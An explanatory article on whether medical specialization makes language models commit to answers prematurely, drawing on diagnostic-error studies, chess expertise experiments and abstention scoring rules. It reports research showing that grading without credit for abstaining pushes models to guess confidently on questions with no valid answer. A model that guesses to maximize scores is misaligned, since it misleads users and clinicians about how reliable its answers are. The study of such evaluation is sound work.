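# Does domain specialization make AI systems commit prematurely to an answer?

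## Premature closure and how it is measured in AI models

Premature closure is the error of committing to a conclusion before the available information supports it. Physicians use the term mostly for diagnosis, when a doctor settles on one explanation of a patient's symptoms and stops considering others. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models often give a definite answer when a careful person would hold back. Researchers have not settled whether training a model for a single field, usually medicine, makes the error more likely.

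*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a case of premature closure that unfolded over four months. A healthy 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy found signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors made vasculitis their provisional diagnosis, gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system, and sent him home when he improved. He felt well over the next month, but repeated scans showed the masses progressing. Four months after his first admission, he came back disoriented and struggling to speak and understand speech. A second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

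Newman-Toker thinks vasculitis was a reasonable working diagnosis. The problem was that the doctors later came to regard this provisional diagnosis as certain and recorded it that way in the notes. The man's improvement on steroids seemed to confirm the diagnosis, though steroids relieve symptoms in many conditions, including tumours with swelling around them.

Premature closure is easily confused with anchoring and overconfidence. Anchoring means giving too much weight to a first impression and adjusting too little when later evidence contradicts it. The man's doctors anchored when they kept their diagnosis through months of worsening scans. Overconfidence means being more confident than one's accuracy justifies. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, as when it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A person can close early without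 being overconfident. For example, a doctor in a crowded clinic may write down a diagnosis that she gives only a 40% chance, and move on.

These distinctions are harder to observe than to state. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) had two assessors review 70 simulated emergencies led by 25 doctors in their first year after medical school. The assessors found premature closure in 78.6% of the sessions and anchoring in 75.7%, and the two tended to occur together. The assessors barely agreed on overconfidence (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The doctors still reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, so at least 42 sessions had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis. This is possible because premature closure is a fault in how a person reaches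 a conclusion, and in an easy case the conclusion may still be right.

The claim that premature closure is a leading cause of diagnostic error rests largely on *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). Graber and colleagues collected 100 cases of error from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, from hospital quality reviews and from voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. The researchers reviewed each case's records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93 they counted 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Organisational problems, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65 of the 100 cases, and errors in thinking contributed to 74. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon,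 which gives some reason to doubt that more knowledge alone would solve the problem.

All 100 cases had already gone wrong, though, so the study doesn't show how often doctors in general close early. Reviewers who know how a case ended may also find it easy to see where the doctor stopped considering alternatives. A later survey also relies on hindsight. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians about their most memorable error and which of ten listed biases might explain it. Sixty per cent named anchoring and 58.5% premature closure, but people don't report their own past reasoning very reliably.

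### How developers specialise a general model

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous and varied body of writing. Each wrong prediction leads to small changes in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions.

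Domain specialization means training a general model further on material from one field. Developers do this in several ways and often combine them.

In continued pretraining, the model is trained further to predict the next word, using medical journals, textbooks or clinical notes. It learns the field's vocabulary and facts, but most of this text is not written as questions with approved answers.

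Fine-tuning uses a narrower set of examples, usually questions with approved answers, and each example shifts the model's weights to make the approved answer more likely. If the examples are exam questions with one correct option each, the model is trained to pick an option but not to reject them all, unless someone adds examples where rejecting them all is the approved answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This doesn't require an approved answer for the model to copy. What the model learns about holding back an answer therefore depends on how the grader scores that choice.

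Med-PaLM was an early specialised model. According to the review *Faithful AI in Medicine*, its developers adapted PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, to medicine using "instruction prompt tuning", a lightweight method related to fine-tuning.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a general model without changing the model's weights. Instructing the model to respond as a careful clinician also leaves its weights unchanged. Search can supply missing facts, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a test gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds no clear answer.

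A study of a "medical model" may not have examined a specialized one. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, applies the term to any model used in a clinical setting, including general models with no further medical training. Measuring the effect of specialization requires comparing a specialized model with its base counterpart, the general model it was built from. A comparison with any other general model mixes the effect of the medical training with differences in size, age and everything else that went into the two models.

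### The paired test

Most medical benchmarks for language models are multiple-choice exams. MedQA, which draws on the United States medical licensing examinations, is the best known. Every question has a correct option, so these exams don't test whether a model can recognize when none of the options is correct.

To make a no-valid-option item, the tester deletes the correct answer from a multiple-choice question and leaves the wrong ones. The false-action rate is the share of such items on which the model still picks a listed answer.

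A model can get a false-action rate of zero by refusing every question, which would make it useless. The tester therefore also needs intact items, questions of the same kind with the correct answer still on the list. The refusing model scores zero on these. A model that always picks an answer has respectable accuracy on intact items but a false-action rate of 100%. Only a model that tells the two kinds of item apart can do well on both.

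For *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took 500 MedQA questions, removed the correct answer from 250, and mixed them with the rest without telling the models that any had been altered. The models could choose an option or abstain, and had to give a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason. Five leading general models picked an answer on 55% to 81% of the questions with no correct option. All five did this less often when instructed to abstain unless highly confident. xAI's Grok 3 improved the most but also lost accuracy on the intact questions, which the researchers could not have detected if they had used only altered ones. The study did not compare a specialized model with its base model, so it shows that general models commit too early but not whether specialization affects this.

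Many medical questions ask for the best next step, and when a tester deletes that option, the second best may still be defensible. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with a different design in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", so the options still included a correct response, and had a clinician check each question. Only 68 questions made it into the test set. A tester who deletes answers without such a check will probably count some sensible choices as false actions.

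The two designs also measure slightly different things. In the 2025 version, a model has to commit to the claim that every other option is wrong, while in the 2026 version it can decline for any reason. Suppose a question describes a textbook case of appendicitis but lists only kidney stone, gastroenteritis, constipation and bladder infection. A model that recognises appendicitis should confidently reject all the options and answer "None of the above". "I don't know" would fit a model that cannot tell appendicitis from a kidney stone. The false-action rate treats both answers alike, as abstentions.

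Asking for more information is different again, because it implies that the case is incomplete and that some obtainable fact would help. A multiple-choice exam can't test this, since nobody is there to reply, so Handler and colleagues also used 861 health conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had supplied scoring criteria. When a question was vague but seemed harmless, such as one from a patient with recurrent hand tremors and little other detail, they counted it as premature closure if the model answered without asking anything. When a question was vague and possibly urgent, they counted it as premature closure if the model gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. Other language models made these judgements, and two of them agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.685). These conversations are closer to what happens in a clinic than exam questions are, but the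 measurement is less objective.

### When answering pays

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose c points and an abstention earn 0, and let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. The expected score for answering is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c.

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, that is, when p + pc > c, or

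p > c / (1 + c).

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which give round thresholds. The last column below shows the result for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at a 60% chance |
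|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The top row describes an ordinary exam, which has no penalty for wrong answers, so the expected score for answering is p. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average if one of them is right, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a grader marks every response as either right or wrong and counts abstentions as wrong, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Even someone who strongly suspects that no listed option is correct loses nothing by picking one. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. With four options, deducting a third of a point gives a blind guess an average score of zero.

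The rule is called Chow's rule, after work Chow published in 1970, long before language models. Textbook versions set the loss from an error at 1 and measure the loss from abstaining relative to it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this form for any number of options. One picks the most probable option and abstains if its probability is no higher than 1 minus the loss from abstaining. On the exam scale above, a wrong answer scores 1 + c points less than a right one, and an abstention scores 1 point less. The relative loss from abstaining is therefore 1/(1 + c), which gives the same threshold, 1 − 1/(1 + c) = c/(1 + c).

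To follow the rule, a model only needs to judge correctly whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. If abstaining incurs a loss of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes. No scoring rule can guarantee that the model will judge this correctly. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, a model that puts its chances at 90% when they are 50% will answer and lose an average of one point per answer.

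In the appendicitis question, the rule doesn't distinguish a model that has found the answer from one that has no preference among the options. Under a penalty of 1, a model should abstain if it gives appendicitis 90% and none of the listed options more than 5%, and it should also abstain if it gives each of the four options about 25%. The result is the same because the rule depends only on the probability of the most likely listed option.

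Frequent abstention also does not show that a model is taking its chance of being right into account. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models on short factual questions, with the threshold for answering stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, although it should have made the models more cautious. A low false-action rate can likewise result from the prompt's wording, which is another reason to check it alongside the results on intact items.

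### An invented example

The following figures are made up. A general model and a version of it fine-tuned on medical questions both take a test of 50 intact items and 50 items with no valid option.

| | General model | Specialised version |
|---|---|---|
| Intact items: right | 35 | 42 |
| Intact items: wrong | 7 | 6 |
| Intact items: abstained | 8 | 2 |
| No-valid-option items: picked a listed answer | 25 | 35 |
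| No-valid-option items: abstained | 25 | 15 |

On the intact items, specialization raises accuracy from 70% to 84%, with one fewer mistake. Answering more often doesn't fully explain the gain, because the share of given answers that are correct also rises, from 83% to 88%. However, the false-action rate rises from 50% to 70%, so the specialized version is worse at declining to choose from a flawed list of answers, despite having more medical knowledge.

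Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the specialised version scores 42 points and the general model 35. At a penalty of 1, the general model loses 32 points for its errors on both halves and scores 3, while the specialised version loses 41 and scores 1. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.78, above which the general model scores higher. At a penalty of 3, the general model scores −61 and the specialised version −81, so both would have done better to abstain throughout.

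The table cannot show why the false-action rate rose. The specialised version may be worse at detecting that the right answer is missing, or it may detect this as well as before but answer anyway more often. The second explanation would fit the drop in abstentions on the intact items from 8 to 2. Each model's stated confidence could help distinguish the two. A stricter confidence threshold would recover much of the loss if the specialised version is still clearly less confident on the no-valid-option items, but it would not help if the model is equally confident on those and the intact items.

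Fifty items of each kind is also a small sample. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 20-point rise in false actions is about 1 to 39 points. The interval would be less than half as wide with 250 items, the number Handler and colleagues took from MedQA.

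## The view that specialists stop looking too soon

In the invented example, a model gained medical knowledge and became worse at rejecting a flawed list of answers. Some doctors and psychologists think expertise can have a similar effect on people. Years of work in one field give a specialist a stock of ready explanations, and one of them comes to mind almost at once. Because that explanation usually fits, the specialist stops looking, even when the right one is different.

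### Specialists outside their field

Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, tested whether specialists diagnose cases from other fields as if they belonged to their own. Thirty-two board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine each reasoned aloud through four cases and gave probabilities for their diagnoses. The specialists proposed more diagnoses inside their own field than outside it, and rated those diagnoses more probable. The researchers write that the data "seem to confirm" a "pull" toward the specialty.

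The number of diagnoses is weak evidence of a bias. A cardiologist knows more heart diseases than a kidney specialist, so her longer list of heart diseases may only reflect what she knows. The higher probabilities are stronger evidence, because knowing many heart diseases is no reason to think a particular patient has one.

Neither result is quite premature closure. A doctor who lists six heart diseases is still considering alternatives, but she may be leaving out diseases of other organs. If the patient has a lung disease, comparing the six won't identify it.

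Scott and Campbell (2018), in *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, explain how such a pull might arise. In routine cases, they write, specialists apply a small set of if-then rules to the symptoms and tend not to form or test hypotheses. In complex cases, what specialists already know comes to mind automatically and affects how they see the problem. When the case is also atypical, they favour explanations from their own field over others that may be just as likely. Scott and Campbell base this last claim partly on the experiment by Hashem and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it.

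Scott and Campbell also cite evidence that specialists working outside their field provide less efficient and lower-quality care than generalists, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. This fits the idea of a pull, but specialists may instead know too little about other fields.

Some of what Scott and Campbell describe is evidence against this view. In one of their examples, a specialist decides that a patient's trouble is not in the joints or muscles, guesses that it is a nerve problem, and suggests a neurologist. They also cite an audit of 120 letters in which specialists replied to general practitioners about diagnostic problems, only 69 of which stated a specific diagnosis. Scott and Campbell consider this a failing because patients can go from one specialist to the next without an answer. But a specialist who rules out her own field and refers the patient elsewhere has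 done roughly what a model does when it rejects all the options. A letter can omit a diagnosis for many reasons, but 51 letters without one are hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists fit every case to their field.

### Experience and second thoughts

In the introduction to *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (2013), Bass, Geddes and colleagues make a related claim about years of practice. They state strongly that physicians become more susceptible to premature closure and less willing to reconsider as they come to rely on automatic recognition.

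Their own experiment gives little support to this view. Nine kidney specialists with more than ten years of experience and six trainees in the specialty each diagnosed ten cases. They committed to a first diagnosis from a short description, then received the rest of the data, with instructions for analysing it, and gave a final diagnosis. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31% to 66% and the trainees' from 40% to 70%. The two groups were about equally likely to change their first diagnosis.

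With only fifteen participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also told everyone to reconsider, so the result shows that experienced doctors can revise a first impression when told to, but not how often they would in a busy clinic. Everyone worked in the same specialty, so the study compares levels of experience and can't isolate the effect of specialization.

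### Confidence on hard cases

People have little reason to keep looking if they feel sure. Graber, who led the study of 100 diagnostic errors, later reviewed the literature with Berner. Their paper, *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* (Berner and Graber, 2008), argues that physicians underestimate how likely their diagnoses are to be wrong. Berner and Graber attribute this partly to the physicians and partly to the system they work in. According to the news service HealthDay, the review says that most diagnostic errors occur when the physician is not in doubt, because a doubtful physician is more likely to seek a specialist's help.

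Missing feedback is one way the system could reinforce overconfidence. Scott and Campbell note that a doctor who discovers a colleague's error rarely tells the colleague, for fear of damaging the relationship. A specialist who never hears about her mistakes could reasonably conclude that she makes few.

Meyer and colleagues measured confidence directly in a 2013 experiment, which the Harvard-affiliated malpractice insurer CRICO describes in *Bold and Wrong*. They gave 118 general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received information in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test, and after each stage they gave their diagnoses and rated their confidence. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was only slightly lower on the harder cases, at 6.4 out of 10 compared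 with 7.2. The more confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, which is how overconfidence could lead to premature closure.

This experiment shows that doctors can be nearly as confident when they are almost always wrong as when they are right more often. But the physicians were generalists, so it can't show that specializing makes this worse.

*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, is a review of 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. Confidence was often poorly calibrated whatever the clinician's experience, with underconfidence in some studies and overconfidence in others. If expertise itself made doctors overconfident, calibration should get worse with experience. Experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence.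 In one study, their first diagnoses were no more accurate than those of less experienced colleagues, but they were more willing to change them and ask for more information.

Still, Aiyer and colleagues' explanation of these findings gives the view some support. They think accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a doctor gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the amount of information. A doctor could therefore grow more confident over a career without becoming more accurate. The review is a rough guide to what happens with real patients, because it did not grade the quality of the studies and most of them used written cases.

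### Familiar solutions in chess

In the Einstellung effect (German for, roughly, "mental set"), a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After practising one long method, over 80% of people failed to notice a shorter method that would also have worked. When a later puzzle could be solved only by the short method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long one. Chess ratings measure skill precisely, which lets researchers quantify how much a familiar idea can impair an expert's performance.

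Five practice puzzles don't make anyone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, tested strong chess players on a position with two ways to force checkmate. One, smothered mate, took five moves and used a well-known queen sacrifice that coaches teach to young players. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit.

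Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The grandmasters all found the three-move mate, but many others did not. The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the shorter mate found it. Weaker players saw only this second version, so their results measure how hard the shorter mate is to find without the distraction.

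| Players | Skill above average, in standard deviations | Found the shorter mate with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

With the familiar solution on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, Masters about as well as Class B players, and Candidate Masters about as well as average players. The familiar solution therefore lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win a game. Twelve other experts looked at both solutions and predicted, on average, that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter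 one, but none did.

The players who failed had not given up sooner than those who succeeded. Both groups typically searched for seven to ten seconds after spotting the smothered mate. Eye tracking suggests that the players who failed were searching in the wrong part of the board, much like a cardiologist who compares six heart diseases when the patient's trouble is in the lungs. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe Candidate Masters who said they were looking for a shorter mate while their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate.

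The researchers think the same mechanism underlies many other biases, including doctors' attachment to their first opinions. For the claim about doctors, they cite a popular book, Groopman's *How Doctors Think*, rather than an experiment of their own.

The chess results also pose the main problem for the view that expertise narrows thinking, because among these players the more expert ones were less likely to get stuck. A second experiment asked players for the best move in four other positions. Grandmasters and International Masters found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. On a fifth, easier position, even the Candidate Masters all found the best move. Bilalić and colleagues credit the strongest players' knowledge. These players had probably seen the rarer pattern often enough for it to come to mind during a few seconds of searching.

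Someone who thinks expertise narrows a person's thinking could answer that few specialists are the equivalent of grandmasters. Among the experts, Candidate Masters got stuck most, and they are already stronger than about 99.9% of rated players if chess ratings follow a normal distribution. Expertise may therefore make a person less flexible for a long time before it makes her more flexible. The experiments don't show this, however, because average players never faced the position with both mates. They did face both versions of the easy fifth position, where the familiar move trapped some of them and none of the experts.

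The chess problems also differ from a question with no valid option, where every listed answer is wrong. Smothered mate does win the game, so the player has no sign that a better answer exists. Experts are good at resisting the familiar move when it is a blunder, and in another eye-tracking experiment all of them avoided it. If specialised models behaved like these players, they would get stuck mostly on plausible second-best answers and would reject plainly wrong ones.

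A third experiment tested whether experts would reject a plan out of habit. Twelve players who specialised in one line of play saw a position where a standard plan worked, then a similar one where a single detail ruled it out. In the last position the detail was still there, but other changes made the plan work again. Only four players, all grandmasters, found it. Most of the others considered the plan and dismissed it. Expertise can thus lead people to dismiss a right answer too quickly as well as to accept a wrong one. A test made up only of questions with no valid option would miss wrongly dismissed answers.

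*Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), another chess study, comes closest to isolating the effect of specialization. It compared players of similar general skill who specialized in different openings, and tested them inside and outside their own opening. Inside it, they searched deeper and considered fewer alternatives, which fits the narrowing view. But they also performed better there, at about the level of players one standard deviation stronger. People who know where to look often search more narrowly, so a narrower search does not by itself prove premature closure.

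### Feeling expert and being expert

The narrowing view could also be about how expert people feel. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied overclaiming, or claiming to know things that don't exist. Their test resembles a no-valid-option item because the right response to an invented term is to say you don't know it.

In one study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were made up, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The same pattern appeared in other subjects and was specific to each subject, so people who felt they knew biology overclaimed in biology. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to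 the Illusion of Knowledge* describes another study in which researchers warned 49 participants that some terms would be fake. Those who considered themselves experts were still more likely to claim familiarity with the fake ones.

These are correlations, so the researchers also tried to make people feel more expert. They randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz about American geography, a hard quiz or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography and were more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. An easy quiz teaches almost nothing, so feeling more expert seems to have been enough to make people claim knowledge they didn't have.

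A later paper by the same researchers, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), reported the opposite effect for real expertise. It combined 17 studies and found that people who knew more about a subject were less likely to overclaim in it. The researchers describe the protection as modest, and it was strongest among people who also felt expert. More knowledgeable people also judged more automatically whether they knew a term, and this went with fewer false claims. That counts somewhat against the idea that fast, automatic recognition causes experts' mistakes.

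This leaves a weaker claim than the one about expertise in general, namely that the danger is greatest when people overestimate their own expertise. Training could plausibly have the same effect on a model if it taught an expert's tone and habits faster than an expert's knowledge, but the studies of overclaiming can't show whether it does.

### The claim about AI

Applied to AI, the view is that a general model trained on one field becomes too quick to give that field's answers and fits every case to one of them, even when the right answer lies outside the field or is missing from the list. This is an extrapolation from studies of people, and none of the experiments on expertise described above involved a language model.

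The claim combines a bias toward the model's own field with a greater readiness to pick a listed answer in any field, and a model could have one without the other. Suppose a general model and a version trained further on cardiology each answer 100 no-valid-option items. Each item lists two heart diagnoses and two lung diagnoses, all wrong. The general model picks a listed answer on 50 items, 25 times a heart diagnosis and 25 times a lung diagnosis. The cardiology version picks one on 70. If it chooses heart diagnoses 45 times and lung diagnoses 25 times, the whole increase is in its own field, as one would expect from Hashem and colleagues' results. If it chooses each kind 35 times, it has become more willing to answer in both fields, and the comparison with specialist doctors explains little.

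Most tests of medical models can't show whether a model commits early because it neglects options outside its field. When every option is a medical diagnosis, a model trained on medicine as a whole has no outside option to neglect. A higher false-action rate on such a test would show that the model commits more readily, but not whether its field contributed to this.

The effect of specialisation is easier to study in models than in doctors, because a tester can often run a specialised model and its base model on the same questions. Nobody can compare a cardiologist with the same person had she never studied cardiology, and people who already tend to think of the heart first may be more likely to choose that career.

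Some of the causes that Scott and Campbell suggest don't apply well to language models, though. They think specialists order too many tests partly for fear that missing a rare disease in their own field would damage their reputation, and a language model has no career to protect. Doctors may also stay overconfident because nobody tells them about their errors, whereas fine-tuning corrects a model's errors on its training examples, but only for the kinds of question those examples include.

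### Referral and base rates

A specialist may have good reason to favor diagnoses in her own field, because other doctors have sent her many of her patients after finding signs of a problem in that field. A disease can therefore be common among her patients even if it is rare in the population.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. It multiplies the odds of a disease before the doctor considers the symptoms by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the symptoms are with the disease than without it:

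odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, a patient has a type of chest pain that is half as likely with heart disease as with other conditions, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. In a cardiology clinic where 75% of patients with chest pain have heart disease, this lowers the odds of heart disease from 3:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. In a general practice where only 10% have it, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:18, or about 5%. The cardiologist is therefore right to favour heart disease on the same symptoms that rightly lead the general practitioner to look elsewhere.

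If the cardiologist applies her clinic's base rate to patients who have not come through referral, she will put heart disease at 60% in a group where about 5% have it. The cases in Hashem and colleagues' experiment had not come through ordinary referral either, so the specialists may have been applying base rates that didn't fit. But a specialist in such an experiment could also reasonably guess that researchers had given her a case because it belonged to her field, so the pull toward her own specialty may partly be a sensible response to the experimental setting.

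Referral can also fail in ordinary practice. LSU Law's *Specialty Blinders* warns that a specialist at the end of a long chain of referrals tends to assume that someone earlier has ruled out everything outside her field. If every doctor in the chain assumes this, nobody has ruled anything out, and the referral is much weaker evidence than it seems that the patient's problem lies in her field.

The same defence would work for a model only if something sorted the questions before they reached it. A hospital could do this by sending only cardiology referrals to a cardiology model. A public chatbot gets whatever people type, so a model there makes the cardiologist's mistake if it treats every chest pain as if a doctor had referred it.

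The model would also need to have learned the right base rates, meaning how common each disease is among patients. Exam questions are a doubtful source for these because examiners choose them to test knowledge and may include rare diseases far more often than they occur in a clinic. A model that learned base rates from exams could therefore overestimate how likely a patient is to have a rare disease.

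Evidence from an individual case must be able to outweigh even correct base rates. If the cardiology patient's symptoms were 30 times as likely with another condition as with heart disease, odds of 3 to 1 in favour of heart disease would fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A model that still put it at 60% would be giving the symptoms too little weight. A tester could check for this by changing the symptoms step by step and comparing how much the specialised model and its base counterpart change their answers.

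None of this would justify picking an answer from a list with no correct option. A referral can make heart disease more likely than lung disease, but it doesn't guarantee that the patient has one of four listed conditions. A model trained only on questions with a correct option might assign zero probability to a list without one, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

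## The view that deeper knowledge protects against early commitment

The strongest chess players were the least likely to get stuck on a familiar solution, and people who knew a subject well claimed to know fewer invented terms from it. Some researchers think this pattern holds generally, and that people commit too early mainly because they know too little. A doctor who knows which findings separate two similar diseases will notice when a patient's findings don't fit the first diagnosis that comes to mind. If language models work the same way, further medical training that adds this kind of knowledge should make them less likely to commit too early.

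### Flawed reasoning or missing knowledge

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking, and many accounts of diagnostic error blame the fast kind. Norman and colleagues argued in 2017 that gaps in knowledge are the main cause. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that both kinds of thinking produce errors and that these errors come from "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge". The word "access" makes this claim hard to refute, because when a doctor knows a disease but doesn't think of it, one reviewer can call the error premature closure and another can call it a failure to retrieve knowledge.

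Graber and colleagues collected 100 diagnostic errors, and reviewers attributed only about 3% of them to missing knowledge, which seems to count against this view. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, reply that such reviews show what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning but not why. In one case, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient whose high white-cell count was a stable feature of a bone-marrow disorder. The reviewers classed this as giving a finding too much weight, but a doctor who didn't know that the disorder can cause a high count could easily have made the same mistake.

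Hindsight makes such reviews even less reliable. Zwaan and colleagues (2017) asked experts on diagnostic error to identify biases in written accounts of doctors working through cases with two equally likely diagnoses. The experts hardly agreed on which biases the doctors had shown. They also found about twice as many biases when the outcome implied that the doctor had chosen wrongly, although the reasoning was the same.

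In *Teaching Critical Thinking*, Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019) disagree with Norman and colleagues and argue that bias contributes to diagnostic errors. They point out that clinical reasoning is fast and rarely written down, and that doctors may be unaware of their own steps. This helps explain why reviewers miss biases, but it makes a lack of knowledge equally hard to rule out.

The two explanations are also compatible. *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* analysed how people talked through multiple-choice questions and found biases in 59% of the items and flawed understanding in 61%, so at least a fifth of the items had both. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure to a similar degree.

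### Teaching doctors to tell diseases apart

An experimenter can avoid the problem of hindsight by giving some doctors more knowledge and then trying to mislead them. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind with 91 second-year residents, doctors still in specialist training, at eight Brazilian hospitals. Availability bias means favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, for instance because the doctor recently saw a patient who had it.

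Each resident spent up to two hours on either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. The residents diagnosed written cases, listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, and picked out findings that pointed to only one diagnosis. They then compared their lists with those of experts.

A week later, in what looked like a separate study, the residents read several cases with a diagnosis attached and judged how likely each diagnosis was. One case was either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. They then diagnosed six new cases, three resembling hepatitis and three resembling inflammatory bowel disease, but all six patients had something else. A resident who had just read about hepatitis might therefore wrongly diagnose it in the three jaundice cases.

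The table gives average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Residents' training | Had just read a look-alike case | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| On this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| On the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

After reading a look-alike case, residents without the relevant training scored 0.12 lower, while those with the training scored almost the same. After such a case, residents without the training also gave the tempting wrong diagnosis twice as often.

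The paper groups these scores differently, calling residents "immunised" if they had trained on the group of diseases in which the experimenters later tried to mislead them. But every resident trained on one of the two groups, so the "non-immunised" residents had the relevant training for the three cases where nobody tried to mislead them. The table separates the effect of training from the effect of the look-alike case.

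Training clearly helped after a look-alike case, by 0.16 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.27). Without one, the gain was 0.05, which could easily be chance. It is less certain that training protected against the bias in particular, beyond making the residents better at diagnosing those diseases, because the difference between the two gains corresponds to the paper's overall comparison of immunised and non-immunised residents, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

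Because this trial randomly assigned what each resident learned, it is the closest human equivalent of comparing a specialised model with its base model. However, the residents' training was unusual in that they had to write down the evidence against each diagnosis, including their own, whereas a model fine-tuned on exam questions may be trained only on the approved answers.

Two Dutch experiments measured residents' knowledge instead of adding to it. In the other 2020 study, Mamede and colleagues tried to mislead 62 residents with look-alike cases, then tested their knowledge by giving them at most two seconds to decide whether a given finding belonged to a given disease. The more knowledgeable half had wrongly given the look-alike diagnosis in an average of 0.35 out of four cases, and the other half in 0.97. When the researchers hadn't tried to mislead them, the averages were 0.52 and 0.61.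 Both halves spent just under 80 seconds on each case designed to mislead them, so the more knowledgeable residents didn't do better by taking longer.

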